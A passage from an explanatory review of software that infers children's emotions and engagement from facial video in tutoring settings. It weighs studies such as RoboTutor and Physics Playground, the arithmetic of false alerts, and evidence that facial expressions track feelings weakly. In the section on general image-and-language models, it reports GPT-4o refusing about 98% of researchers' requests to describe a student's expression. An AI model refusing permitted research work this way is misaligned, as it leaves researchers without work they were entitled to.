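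For the RoboTutor study, Agarwal and Mostow had 229 screen recordings, totaling more than 100 hours, of children aged 6 to 12 in Tanzania who took turns on two tablets. Each recording showed the lesson with the camera's picture in a small window, 192 pixels wide and 148 high. A child's face had to fill about half the window's width to reach the 100 pixels at which OpenFace works best.

Labeling 100 hours by hand was impractical, so Agarwal and Mostow chose about 345 ten-second clips from 17 of the recordings. Five people judged them independently: a Kenyan professor, two Tanzanian academics and two American psychology undergraduates. For each clip, a judge first watched only the video of the child and labeled the child's state. The judge then watched the same ten seconds with the whole screen visible, including the exercise and the child's touches, and labeled the state again. If the label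 changed, the lesson on the screen was probably the reason, though seeing the child a second time may sometimes have been enough.

Kappa was 0.58 between East African judges, 0.47 between American judges, and 0.41 between judges from different groups. The highest of these is just below what BROMP requires, but BROMP observers can see the whole classroom and leave out doubtful cases. Culture may explain why agreement was lowest across the groups, but the groups also differed in other ways. The East Africans understood the Swahili the children and the tutor spoke, and they were much further along in their careers. The researchers trained the software on only the East African labels.

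The judges had trouble telling frustration from confusion, and these were also the labels they changed most often after seeing the screen. A child who doesn't understand a question and a child whose correct answer the tablet keeps rejecting may make the same face. When the researchers merged the six states into pleasant (delight and surprise), unpleasant (boredom, confusion and frustration) and neutral, kappa rose to 0.63 for the face alone and 0.65 with the whole screen.

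The software learned from labels that judges had given from the face alone. This is reasonable because the program has only the camera, but the judges sometimes revised those labels when they knew more.

### Training with pseudo-labels

The judges agreed on 231 of the clips, of which 98 were neutral, 91 unpleasant and 42 pleasant. That is very little to train on, so Agarwal and Mostow extended it with *pseudo-labels*, which are labels that the software itself assigns to clips no person has judged. It worked like this:

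1. The researchers trained a *random forest* on the clips that people had labelled. This is a set of simple decision trees, each of which votes for pleasant, unpleasant or neutral.
2. From a pool of 1,007 unlabelled clips, the program picked the ten whose measurements were closest to those of any labelled clip.
3. The forest voted on these ten. If at least 90% of the trees chose the same state, the clip received that state as its pseudo-label.
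4. The program added the newly labelled clips to the training set, trained a new forest and went back to step 2.

It continued until it had used up the whole pool.

Suppose the judges labelled a clip of a child grinning close to the screen as pleasant. An unlabelled clip has nearly the same measurements, and 94 of 100 trees classify it as pleasant, so it is added to the training set with that label. In a later round, it may be the nearest neighbour of a clip with a slightly weaker smile, which then gets the same label, so the judges' labels gradually extend to clips they never watched.

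This works if clips with similar measurements usually show the same state. If a scowl of concentration and a scowl of frustration have similar measurements, a wrong label can spread in the same way, and the forest's confidence may rise with each round. The order in which the program picks clips also matters. Accuracy was ten percentage points lower when the program picked ten clips at random in each round instead of the ten nearest.

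### How good is 88%?

With pseudo-labels, the software matched the judges' label on 88% of test clips. The best of seven ordinary methods, a random forest trained only on the clips that people had labelled, matched it on 61%. Always guessing "neutral", the most common state, would be right on 98 of the 231 clips (about 42%). The 88% result is a large improvement, but the test was small and in some ways easy.

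The researchers tested the software on five children, one at a time, training it on the other children each time. This is the right kind of test for a tutor that will be used with new children. But they reported only the median result, so readers can't tell how badly the software did on the worst child. The test sets may also have been very uneven in size, because seven recordings supplied 285 of the original clips, about 41 each, while ten others supplied only about six each.

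Agarwal and Mostow also don't say whether they removed the held-out child's unlabelled clips from the pool of 1,007. If those clips stayed in, the software had already adjusted to that child's face before the test, and 88% would be too high for a new child.

The clips were probably easier to label than expressions in an ordinary lesson, because the researchers had picked most of them for extreme measurements and then dropped those on which the judges disagreed. When they put the 114 disputed clips back into the test, accuracy fell from 88% to 56%. Part of that fall was unavoidable, because where two judges disagree the software can match only one of them and so earns at most half a point. If the test consisted of the disputed clips and the 55 agreed clips that the researchers had kept out of training, the highest possible score was (55 + 57)/169, or 66%. The judges disagreed on a third of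 the clips, and a tablet tutor that responds to feelings would have to handle such moments in a classroom too.

Accuracy also fell, to 57%, when the researchers scored the same software against the labels the American judges agreed on, a test that differed mainly in whose judgments counted as correct.

In most of the mistakes that Agarwal and Mostow describe, the software labelled bored children as neutral. They suggest that boredom often doesn't show on the face, and that a tutor may need posture or the sound of the child's voice to detect it. The detector ran on a Windows PC, so the study didn't test whether a tablet could run it during a lesson.

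### What counts as "engaged"

Engagement might seem easier to label than frustration, but researchers don't agree on what it is. Khan and colleagues reviewed 30 collections of recordings and other data that researchers had built to train engagement detectors for online or computer-based learning. They found few that used an established psychological scale. Five of the collections show how far apart the definitions are:

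| What the label records | Who supplied it | What each label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the screen, at paper or elsewhere | Untrained online workers | A single image |
| Mind wandering or not | Students and untrained observers | 12 seconds |
| Six levels, from very little to very much engagement | Students | 2 minutes |
| Four levels, from completely disengaged to highly engaged | Experts | 5 minutes |
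| A position on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 | Untrained observers | 30 minutes |

A girl who stares at her worksheet while daydreaming would be labeled as looking at her paper in one of these collections and as disengaged in another. A detector that is 90% accurate on one collection is therefore not necessarily better than one that is 70% accurate on another, since the two may detect different things.

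The length of video that each label covers also matters. Studies that Khan and colleagues cite found that learners change state roughly every ten seconds to a minute, so a single label for half an hour combines many states. Whitehill and colleagues found that judges agreed more on ten-second clips than on sixty-second ones, which supports RoboTutor's choice of ten seconds.

The youngest students whose ages the review gives are 13, although one collection without stated ages covers school grades 1 to 12. Khan and colleagues recommend collecting self-reports and observers' labels together. Given the *Crystal Island* results, it seems wise to record the two separately rather than average them into a single score.

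For *A HeARTfelt Robot* (2024), in which children talked about art with a robot, two people coded engagement from video as negative, neutral or positive, with a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80. They marked only the clearly positive or negative moments, and every unmarked moment counted as neutral, so "neutral" may include moments that neither of them had thought much about. The labels in *ChildGaze* (2026) record something more visible, whether each child in a scene is taking part in a shared activity, and kappa was higher, at 0.86. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but as with the older adults, people agreed more about what someone was doing than about a state they had to infer.

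In *The Peer Data Labelling System (PDLS)*, Parsonage, Horton and Read had pupils do the labelling. Pupils aged 11 to 15 at a UK secondary school worked in pairs. One did a task about codes and ciphers on a laptop while the other watched and logged each change between "engaged" and "disengaged". The observer could not look at the laptop's screen, and so lacked the on-screen context that had led RoboTutor's judges to change their labels.

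The method takes little effort, and it produced 221,300 labelled images from the 17 usable videos. But neighbouring images in a video are nearly identical, so this is still a small sample of children. About 90% of the images are labelled "engaged", so a model could reach about 90% accuracy by giving every image that label.

In a follow-up with 11- and 12-year-olds, pupils rated the accuracy of their own judgements at 8.7 out of 10 on average and their classmates' at 8.0. They rated their trust in a system that would monitor their engagement lower, at 6.7. Parsonage and colleagues had not yet validated the labels, and they could not calculate agreement between observers (kappa) because each learner had only one. They did review ten of the moments that pupils had logged as disengaged. Most of the learners were looking away, laughing or talking, but three seemed to be working.

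## How software turns facial measurements into an inferred state

By this stage, the software has converted the video of the girl adding fractions into a table of facial measurements. Ten seconds of video at 30 pictures a second gives 300 rows, one for each picture. The classifier, the program that assigns the state, must reduce these rows to one word or output nothing.

### One ten-second window

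The program usually starts by summarising each column. Take the lowered brow, which OpenFace rates from 0 to 5, and average it over each second. The girl's ten values might be:

0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.0, 1.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4

The maximum is 2.2, the median is 0.55, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary, is about 0.8. Her four-second frown raises the maximum and the standard deviation but hardly moves the median. A frown that lasted all ten seconds would raise the median and leave the standard deviation near zero. Bosch and colleagues used these three statistics for each facial measurement.

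Agarwal and Mostow kept only one number per measurement. Of the formulas they tried, an average that gives more weight to the middle of the clip worked best. This suited their clips, most of which they had centred on an unusual moment. Tutoring software running live can't predict when such a moment will come, so the clips it analyses will often start or end partway through a frown.

The next step is to subtract the student's own baseline, as OpenFace does for action units. If the girl's maximum is usually 0.9, her 2.2 in this window is 1.3 above normal. A boy with heavy brows, whose maximum is usually 1.9, could also reach 2.2 and be only 0.3 above his normal. Not every system makes this correction for every measurement. Agarwal and Mostow rescaled each measurement between its lowest and highest values in the whole set of clips, so a child who always sits close to the tablet looks much like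 one who has just leaned in.

The classifier combines the corrected numbers into a score. In a random forest of 100 trees, for example, 62 votes for "confused" give a score of 0.62. The program then compares the score with a threshold the developer chose. A score of 0.62 produces the output "confused" if the threshold is 0.5, but no output if it is 0.7. A lower threshold flags more students who are confused, but also more who are not.

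When software gives a student a confusion score of 0.62, the chance that she is confused is often lower than 62%. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of video windows with and without confusion, because a classifier trained on few examples of a state tends to miss it. Bosch and colleagues balanced their data by discarding some windows of the common states or by creating artificial examples of the rare state, each a blend of two real ones. This training treats confusion as if it were as common as all other states combined, so the scores are too high for an ordinary lesson, where confusion is rarer.

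### Testing on new students

A detector can do well in a test by learning to recognise individual students. If half the students in a class are bored in 80% of their time windows and the other half in 20%, a program that recognises each face and outputs that student's usual state will be right 80% of the time without detecting boredom. It would do no better than chance on students who weren't in its training data.

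A classifier meant to detect engagement can easily learn to identify students by accident. In *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026) examined how CLIP, a neural network that matches pictures with text, represents 300 stills of students at their webcams. The stills clustered by student and visual appearance, including lighting and background, and every cluster contained all four levels of engagement. This suggests that the student's identity is the easiest thing for a classifier to learn from such pictures.

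To estimate how well a detector works on new students, developers need to put all of each student's recordings in either the training data or the test data. If they instead shuffle short segments of the recordings, called windows, before splitting them, windows recorded seconds apart end up in both sets, and the resulting accuracy applies at best to students in the training data. A school that buys a detector will use it, at least at first, on children who were not in that data.

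### The Physics Playground study

The study by Bosch and colleagues is among the most thorough tests of face-based detectors in a school. The participants were 137 eighth and ninth graders, mostly 13 to 15 years old, at a public school in the southeastern United States. They played *Physics Playground*, a game in which the player draws ramps, levers, pendulums and springboards to bring a ball to a balloon. About 20 students played at a time, on desktop computers in the school's computer lab with a $30 webcam on top of each monitor.

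Observers using BROMP went round the room and made 1,767 successful observations of the students' states over two days. Engagement made up 77.6% of them, frustration 13.5%, boredom 4.3%, and delight and confusion 2.3% each. Commercial software measured 19 action units and head position in the seconds before each observation. Another program measured how much the student moved.

At the start of each session, students adjusted their cameras to centre their faces, with researchers there to help. Even so, the software could not find a usable face in 34% of cases, because students turned away, moved quickly, sat in bad light or put their hands to their faces. The results below cover only the remaining two thirds. The software would probably fail more often with a tablet lying on a desk.

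The researchers built a separate detector for each state. They trained each one on a random two thirds of the students and tested it on the rest, repeating this 150 times with new random splits. The average AUC was 0.61 for boredom, 0.63 for frustration, 0.65 for confusion, 0.68 for engagement and 0.87 for delight. A detector for off-task behaviour, such as chatting about something else or using a phone, reached 0.82.

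Delight was the easiest state to detect because students smiled and moved about. Variation in cheek raising, which is part of a smile, differed between delight and the other states by more than two standard deviations. The boredom detector relied on smaller differences, mainly in body movement and side-to-side head turning. Bosch and colleagues suggest that bored students were looking at other people's screens. For engagement, no measurement differed by even a fifth of a standard deviation, and engaged students mostly had neutral faces.

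The best window length also varied by emotion, from 3 seconds for delight to 12 seconds for boredom and confusion. Using a 10-second window for every emotion, as the RoboTutor study did, is therefore a compromise.

These figures are probably a little too high, because Bosch and colleagues tried 14 types of classifier and several window lengths and reported the best combination for each state. Some of those combinations will have done best by luck. There was also very little data on the rare states. Only about 35 usable windows showed confusion, so its AUC of 0.65 could easily have been different with another class of students. None of the figures comes from a tablet. The ETH Zurich tablet study, which reported an AUC of 0.73, inferred only whether adults felt pleasant or unpleasant.

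### How many boredom alerts are right?

An AUC does not tell a teacher how often to believe an alert. To find out, assume that the scores of bored and other windows follow two bell curves of equal width, with the bored curve shifted *d* standard deviations to the right. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For an AUC of 0.61, d is about 0.4, so the curves overlap almost completely. Put the threshold halfway between their centres. The detector then flags Φ(d/2) of the bored windows, which is Φ(0.2), or about 58%. This share is its *sensitivity*. It also correctly leaves 58% of the other windows alone, which is its *specificity*.

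If students were bored in 10% of windows, a rate chosen only for illustration, 100 out of 1,000 windows would show a bored student. The detector would flag 58 of those, plus 42% of the other 900, or 378. Of its 436 alerts, 58 would be correct, or about 13%.

A stricter threshold doesn't help much. If the developer allows false alarms in only 5% of the windows without boredom, the detector raises 45 false alerts and catches only about 11 of the 100 windows with boredom, so about one alert in five is right. If it detected boredom as well as the Physics Playground detector detected delight, with an AUC of 0.87, about 29% of its alerts would be right at the balanced threshold.

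The bell curves are a simplification, but Bosch and colleagues also published how often each detector was right and wrong, so the same arithmetic works on the real figures:

| State | State present: flagged | State absent: flagged | Share of windows with the state | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 58% | 36% | 4% | 6% |
| Confusion | 42% | 25% | 3% | 4% |
| Delight | 69% | 17% | 3% | 11% |
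| Frustration | 59% | 37% | 14% | 21% |
| Engagement | 66% | 39% | 75% | 83% |
| Off-task behaviour | 65% | 18% | 5% | 15% |

"Right" here means the observer chose the same label. The engagement detector's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a program that labeled every window "engaged" would be right 75% of the time.

A program could wait for several alerts in a row before it acts. This would reduce false alarms from random errors, such as a frame in which the software misplaced the mouth. It wouldn't help a student whose ordinary working face resembles the expressions the detector classifies as boredom, because the detector will misclassify her all year.

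### Other days and other groups

Light, mood and the novelty of the game change from one day to the next, so a detector trained on Monday might fail on Tuesday. Bosch and colleagues trained detectors on data from one day and tested them on different students, using data from either the same day or the other day. The average AUC was 0.640 within a day and 0.627 across days. Testing on class periods missing from the training data lowered performance by about two percentage points. These results are encouraging, but two days in the same room are a mild test, and the study did not compare, say, autumn with spring.

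They ran similar tests across gender and ethnicity. Detectors trained on boys and tested on girls, or the reverse, had an average AUC of 0.730, compared with 0.724 when trained and tested on the same gender. For ethnicity, two researchers judged from the videos whether each student was white, and put everyone else in a single group. Detectors trained on one group and tested on the other had an average AUC of 0.722. Testing across these groups lowered accuracy for engagement and frustration but raised it for some other states. For example, a confusion detector trained on white students had an AUC of 0.77 on the other group and 0.67 on white students.

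Bosch and colleagues attribute the detector's surprising rise in performance on unfamiliar faces to base rates. Confusion was almost twice as common among the white students, so training on them gave the detector more examples of it. Chance may also explain some of the rise, because each group had so few windows showing confusion.

Bosch and colleagues seem too generous in calling the results strong evidence that the detectors carry over between ethnic groups. The non-white group combines students who may have little in common, and the researchers could not test any of its subgroups separately. An equal AUC also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because a detector can rank the windows equally well within two groups and still give one group higher scores throughout. With a single threshold for everyone, that group would get more false alarms. The study does show that the detectors' performance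 did not collapse on students of a different gender or appearance, which could have happened.

The few other tests they cite had mixed results. Whitehill's team trained an engagement detector on 26 Black students, and its AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.69 when they tested it on eight white and Asian American students. Grafsgaard and colleagues found that smiling was associated with confidence in one's own ability among middle-school students but not among college students. A detector trained on undergraduates may therefore infer the wrong state from a twelve-year-old's smile, and six-year-olds are even further in age from the students it was trained on.

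### Faces and activity logs

Every tutoring program already records what the student does, such as how long a level took and how often she restarted it. Bosch, Chen and colleagues, in *Accuracy vs. Availability Heuristic in Multimodal Affect Detection in the Wild*, used the Physics Playground data to compare the camera with such logs. They tested detectors based on the face, on the logs, and on both, using the same windows each time:

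| | Face | Activity logs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom (AUC) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Confusion (AUC) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Delight (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Engagement (AUC) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Frustration (AUC) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average (AUC) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Share of all cases in which it works | 65% | 94% | 98% |

The face wins on average, but largely because of delight and engagement, when a tutor would mostly want to leave the student alone. Averaged over boredom, confusion and frustration, the camera's lead is only 0.60 against 0.57. For confusion the logs did slightly better than the face. (The face-based confusion detector also scored lower here than in the later study, 0.57 against 0.65, with somewhat different tests. This gives an idea of how unstable results for a rare state are.)

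In the "both" column, one detector scores the face, another scores the logs, and a third program combines the two scores. The researchers also tried feeding all the measurements into a single detector. That raised the result for detecting confusion to 0.66 but lowered the result for boredom to 0.52, which is close to guessing.

Combining facial data with logs produces an answer in 98% of cases, because the software can use the logs when it can't find a face. The combined detectors had an average AUC of 0.69 when the face was available, but 0.58 when it was missing, which was about a third of the time. If the dashboard shows the same symbol in both cases, a teacher can't tell which answers are less reliable.

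Log detectors can also perform worse on groups of students they weren't trained on. Bosch and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Ocumpaugh's team trained log detectors on urban, suburban and rural students together and got an average AUC of 0.65. Detectors trained on one group and tested on another had an AUC of 0.52.

In *Detecting Behavioral Engagement of Students in the Wild*, Okur, Aslan and colleagues (2019) at Intel used the logs more simply, to help detect whether students were on task rather than what they felt. Their system first checks the web addresses in the logs to see whether the student is actively using the learning platform, and analyses the camera image only if she is. Adding the logs raised the F1 score from 0.77 to 0.82. F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. The model is built to work without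 adjustment to each student, and the researchers report that it also worked with a different class and in different subjects.

The order of the two steps makes sense because, if a student has a video site open, the program can establish that she is off task without analysing her face.

### Predicting that a child will give up

Boote and colleagues on the RoboTutor team trained a network without human labels. It uses the tablet's front camera to predict whether a child in Tanzania will finish the current activity or abandon it. The tablet records which happens, so nobody has to decide what the child felt.

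The researchers' network processes the visual measurements in order and retains information from earlier moments. They trained it to predict at every step, including the end, whether the activity would be finished or abandoned, which pushes it to detect early signs. When 40% of the activity remained, its accuracy was 73.3%, with finished and abandoned activities weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing.

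Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to a useful classroom tool for young children on tablets, because it uses that device and age group and its prediction comes early enough to act on. But most of its warnings could also be false. If children abandon one activity in ten (again an invented rate) and the network is equally accurate for both outcomes, about 23% of its warnings will be right. A false warning may do little harm if the tutor only offers some encouragement.

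The prediction doesn't include the reason a child is disengaging. Boote and colleagues compared activities and found two distinct causes. A tutor would need to know which one applied before choosing a response, since a child about to quit because the exercise is too hard needs something different from one who finds it dull.

### Cameras on the classroom wall

All these studies had a camera in front of each student. Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) instead used cameras at the front of the room to try to estimate engagement in ordinary lessons at a German secondary school, in *Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom*. The students were two to ten metres away, and at that distance OpenFace could process only about 30% to 40% of a student's face images with high confidence.

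Researchers filmed 128 students but analysed 15, seven in grade 8 and eight in grade 12, chosen because they appeared often and were easy to see. Two raters scored each student's visible engagement second by second, on a scale from disturbing the lesson to taking an active part. The system had to classify engagement as low, medium or high.

Because several faces appear in every picture, the software used face recognition to pick out the same student throughout the recordings.

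The researchers trained one network to estimate which way a head is turned and another to sort faces into seven categories of expression. They then trained classifiers on the features each network extracted from the classroom faces, and always tested them on a student whose recordings they had left out of the training. The best AUC was 0.62 in grade 8 and 0.72 in grade 12, both with features from the head-direction network. Features from the expression network reached only 0.62 in grade 12, so head direction was more informative than expression for the older students.

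A teacher would mainly want to find students who have stopped paying attention, and the system failed to do this. Of the seconds with low engagement, one of the best grade 12 classifiers recognised about 10% and labelled 46% as *high*. Low engagement made up only a tenth of the data, so the software had few examples to learn from. Some of these students may also have been good at looking attentive.

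Accuracy improved when the researchers adapted the classifier to each student. The software selected the 60 seconds of a student's video where its predictions were least certain, and was retrained on the raters' labels for those seconds. This raised the AUC by 0.084 on average, but the share of low-engagement seconds the software recognised in grade 12 rose to only about 19%. To get the same gain, a school would need somebody to watch and label a minute of video of every student, and the system would have to keep a separate model for each student.

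Sümer and colleagues intended their method for research on teaching, with the videos deleted and only figures for the whole group kept. They "strongly oppose" using it to monitor real classrooms, for ethical reasons and because nobody has measured how such monitoring affects students' motivation and learning.

### Posed faces and real ones

Developers often advertise accuracies above 90%, which are hard to reconcile with these results. Much of the difference comes from the test pictures. Bosch and colleagues cite tests of CERT, the research version of the software they used. Its accuracy in judging whether an action unit was present, a step that comes before inferring any feeling, was 90.1% on posed faces and 79.9% on spontaneous ones.

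Posed expressions are easier for software to classify. People who act out anger for a camera usually show it strongly and face the lens in good light. The label is certain because the photographer asked for anger. Posed collections also leave out the half-formed expressions that fill most of a lesson. The software has a further advantage if the same people appear in both the training and test pictures.

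Acted expressions can also differ from real ones. Bosch and colleagues describe a study by Hoque and colleagues in which only 10% of people acting frustrated smiled, compared with 90% of those who were really frustrated. Software trained on the acted faces would learn to treat a smile as a sign that a student isn't frustrated, and would misread most students who are.

*ClassMood* describes a web tool that lets teachers without programming skills sort students' expressions into seven categories. Its developers compared five algorithms, chose a neural network, and trained it on pictures from two public collections. The network's accuracy was "excellent" on the training data and 67.53% on expressions collected in classrooms.

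Part of that gap is unrelated to classrooms, since almost any network does better on pictures it has already seen. The number that matters is 67.53%, but it is hard to judge without knowing how common each category was. Guessing at random among seven categories would be right about 14% of the time, but if two thirds of the faces were neutral, always answering "neutral" would do about as well as the tool. The figure is at least in line with other tests on unposed pictures. Sümer and colleagues' expression network got 58% on a large, varied collection with seven categories, and OpenFace 3.0 got about 60% with eight.

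The RoboTutor detector matched East African judges' labels much better than American judges' labels, which suggests that at least the labels people give to expressions vary from place to place. Some developers still assume that an expression means the same thing everywhere. Nand et al. (2026), in *A Real-Time Deep Learning Framework for Classroom Facial Expression Recognition*, start from the premise that emotions are inborn and that culture, race and education do not influence them. If that were true, developers could train their software on pictures from anywhere.

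### General image-and-language models

General models that take a picture and a written question might make special training unnecessary. A developer could submit a picture of a student and ask whether she looks confused. Several widely used models did poorly at this in tests from 2025 and 2026.

Wang, Yang and Chen (2025), in *Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students' Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions*, tested two open models, Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion), on 5,000 pictures from recordings of 82 Asian students watching online lessons. There were 1,000 pictures each of confused, distracted, happy, tired and neutral faces. Llama chose the right category for 51% of the pictures and Qwen for 55%. Random guessing would get 20% right.

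Performance varied widely between states, which the averages don't show. Both models were good at identifying "happy", with F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.83. For "confused", Qwen scored 0.65 and Llama 0.27. Both rarely answered "distracted" and identified only 1% to 2% of the distracted students. This is surprising because the instructions defined distraction by visible signs, such as looking away from the screen. They also defined confusion partly as frowning, so Qwen's higher score may reflect only an ability to detect frowns. The test had equal numbers of each state, so the alert problem would make the results worse in a lesson where confusion is rare.

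Goyal and colleagues tested five models (CLIP, BLIP, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and OpenAI's GPT-4o) on 300 clips from DAiSEE, a collection of webcam videos of 112 people taking online lessons. Each model had to choose among four levels of engagement using one still from the middle of each ten-second clip. The best result was 39% accuracy, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common level. Its kappa was about 0.10, hardly better than chance.

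Goyal and colleagues compare this with 59% and 62% for networks that other researchers had trained on DAiSEE. The gap is smaller than it looks because those networks were tested on the full test set, where the most common level makes up nearly half the clips. They beat the simplest guess, always choosing the most common level, by 11 to 14 points, compared with 4 for the best general model. Only four of the 1,784 clips in the full test set show a student who is not engaged at all, so a network can do well on DAiSEE without ever recognising the students a teacher would worry about.

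In some cases, the wording of the prompt affected the model's answer more than the picture did. LLaVA's accuracy on the same stills ranged from 5% to 39% depending on the prompt. When GPT-4o was given the same prompt three times with some randomness switched on, its answers all matched for only 68% of the stills. A teacher could therefore see the same student labelled "barely engaged" or "engaged" depending on the run.

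When researchers prompted GPT-4o to describe the student's facial expression before rating it, the model refused about 98% of the time, replying that it could not help with identifying or describing people from photographs. Their program counted each refusal as the second-highest level of engagement, which alone gave the model 36% accuracy. A school dashboard with the same rule would report students as fairly engaged even though the model had not assessed them.

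The models did much better on pictures of whole classrooms. CLIP reached a kappa of 0.60 and GPT-4o 0.58, and GPT-4o did not refuse. But this task was easier than inferring one student's state from her face, because the labels came from what students were visibly doing. A raised hand counted as the highest engagement, reading and writing came next, and a phone or a bowed head counted as none.

All of these models are old by late 2026, and stronger ones may well do better, but some of the difficulty will remain. The detectors in the Physics Playground study relied heavily on movement, such as a head turning from side to side, which a single still can't capture. Trained observers also often disagree on the labels that any model would have to match.

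## What a child's face can and cannot reveal about feeling

Software that infers emotions from faces can make two kinds of error. It can mismeasure a facial movement, for example by registering a shadow on the forehead as a lowered brow. It can also measure the movement correctly but infer the wrong feeling, as when a girl adding fractions lowers her brow in concentration and the software labels her "frustrated". Better cameras and models mainly reduce the first kind of error, because the second depends on how people's expressions relate to their feelings.

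Software still often misreads facial movements outside the laboratory. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of research on faces and feelings, reports that software agrees with expert coders on more than 90% of facial movements if the pictures are posed, frontal and well lit. In a 2017 competition with more ordinary pictures, accuracy fell below 83% and the F1 score below 0.65, although the programs had a million training images. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) used human coders to analyse 604 photographs because the available software systematically got certain movements wrong.

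Mismeasuring a facial movement can make a detector look better. In the iPad study by Whitehill and colleagues, a raised upper lip was one of the five strongest signs of high engagement. The researchers suspected that students resting their hands on their mouths had corrupted the lip measurement. A detector that relies on this kind of error may stop working in a class where children sit differently.

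### How often anger comes with a scowl

Barrett and colleagues tested what they call the common view that people smile when happy, scowl when angry and so on, consistently enough for others to infer the feeling from the face. They judged the evidence by three standards. *Reliability* is how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face. *Specificity* is how rarely people make that face for other reasons, so a scowl has low specificity for anger if people also scowl when they are confused or have a stomach ache. *Generality* is whether the pattern holds in other situations, cultures and age groups.

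An anger detector with low reliability misses angry children, one with low specificity flags children who aren't angry, and one with low generality may do well in the developer's tests but badly in a school.

In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that angry people scowl about 25% of the time on average. By the review's standards, that is weak reliability (20% to 40%); strong reliability starts at 70%. The 25% figure also limits how much anger software can detect from scowls. Software that detects 80% of real scowls can find 20% of anger (0.8 × 0.25), and flawless software would find 25%.

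In a study that Barrett and colleagues describe, researchers filmed families at home over four days and picked out situations likely to involve anger, such as quarrels with siblings, reprimands and homework. The children raised their voices in 42% of these situations, whined in about 21% and scowled in only 16.2%. The researchers suggested that whining works because parents can ignore a face more easily than a noise.

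Nobody confirmed that the children were angry each time, so the rate among children who were angry could be higher. Homes also differ from classrooms, where a child may have to be angry quietly. But another study, of 7- to 9-year-olds discussing a conflict with their mothers, also found low reliability and specificity.

Researchers know much less about specificity, because most studies record which faces people make during an emotion but not how often they make the same faces without it. This gap is probably more serious for a school. D'Mello's meta-analysis found that anger is rare in lessons, so even occasional scowls from children who aren't angry can cause most of the anger alerts.

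The review concentrates on six basic emotions, but boredom and confusion matter more for tutoring. Barrett and colleagues argue that their conclusions extend to other emotions because studies of those have the same weaknesses. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it doesn't establish how often bored pupils look bored.

### Is the link weak or strong?

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of how often each of the six emotions occurs together with its expected face. On a scale where 1 would mean that the face always came with the emotion, the average was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones, such as one movement out of several. The correlation between the intensity of the feeling and the intensity of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably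 come with their predicted faces. An earlier version of the analysis, with 76 studies and 4,487 participants, gave similar averages.

The gap between 0.13 and 0.23 matters for detector design. If the software requires the whole textbook expression, it will miss most cases. If it accepts a lowered brow alone, it will catch more of them but also wrongly flag more children who are squinting at small print.

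A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the link is up to one and a half times as large as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than about three quarters of the pooled results published in social and personality psychology. It also objects that the meta-analysis left some relevant studies out of its main analyses, including those that compared the same person at different moments, and argues that including them would make the effects even larger.

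The second objection is more relevant to tutoring software, which can follow one child for months and compare her face with how it usually looks. If changes in one person's face track feelings better than differences between people's faces do, a detector with a good baseline for each child could do better than the averages above.

The first objection is correct but doesn't help a teacher much. The two sides disagree partly over the word "reliably", which one uses to mean "more often than chance" and the other to mean "usually". A correlation of 0.30 is large for social psychology. Between a face score and an emotion present half the time, it would correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.67, assuming bell-shaped scores. The face-based detectors averaged the same AUC in the comparison with activity logs.

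A scowl can be real evidence of anger even when most scowls come from pupils who aren't angry. Suppose pupils are angry in 20 of 1,000 time windows and scowl in a quarter of those, which gives 5 scowls. Suppose they also scowl in 5% of the other 980 windows (an invented rate, since the studies seldom report it), which gives 49. A scowl then raises the chance of anger more than fourfold, from 2% to about 9%, but 49 of the 54 scowls come from pupils who aren't angry. The absence of a scowl is almost uninformative, since it lowers the chance of anger only from 2% to 1.6%.

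The best evidence for a link between facial expressions and feelings comes from averages over many people. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 evocative videos. The average facial response to a video predicted the average reported feeling with "remarkable accuracy", and the researchers could distinguish at least 21 kinds of experience in what people said they felt. But individual expressions varied a great deal.

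Averages do better because individual quirks cancel out. Suppose 25 pupils watch the same video and share the same feeling about each passage, and each pupil's face score has a correlation of 0.30 with that feeling. If their errors are independent, the correlation for the class average is

√(0.09 / (0.09 + 0.91/25)) ≈ 0.84

where 0.09 is the square of 0.30 and 0.91 is the remaining variation. So a face-based system could be fairly good at finding the dull part of an educational video while being poor at judging any one viewer. This is a much better case for anonymous class averages than for a symbol beside each child's name.

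Averaging readings across a class works only if the errors are independent. If a hard passage makes the whole class frown in concentration, and the software counts frowns as displeasure, adding more pupils makes the wrong answer more stable.

### Smiling at a broken form

Software measures smiles well, and the Physics Playground detectors were far better at recognizing delight than anything else. But *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) reports a situation in which a smile was almost worthless as evidence of delight.

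In the first experiment, 15 employees of a large company, aged 25 to 40, described a frustrating experience and a delightful one to an on-screen character. The researchers encouraged them to show the feeling in their faces and voices. In the second, 27 graduate students filled in a web form designed to be infuriating. It rejected the date without having specified a format, required at least 500 characters of autobiography, and ended with a nearly illegible text puzzle that counted every answer as wrong. The form also displayed a false statement that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. It then prompted the students to look at the camera and explain why they had been so slow.

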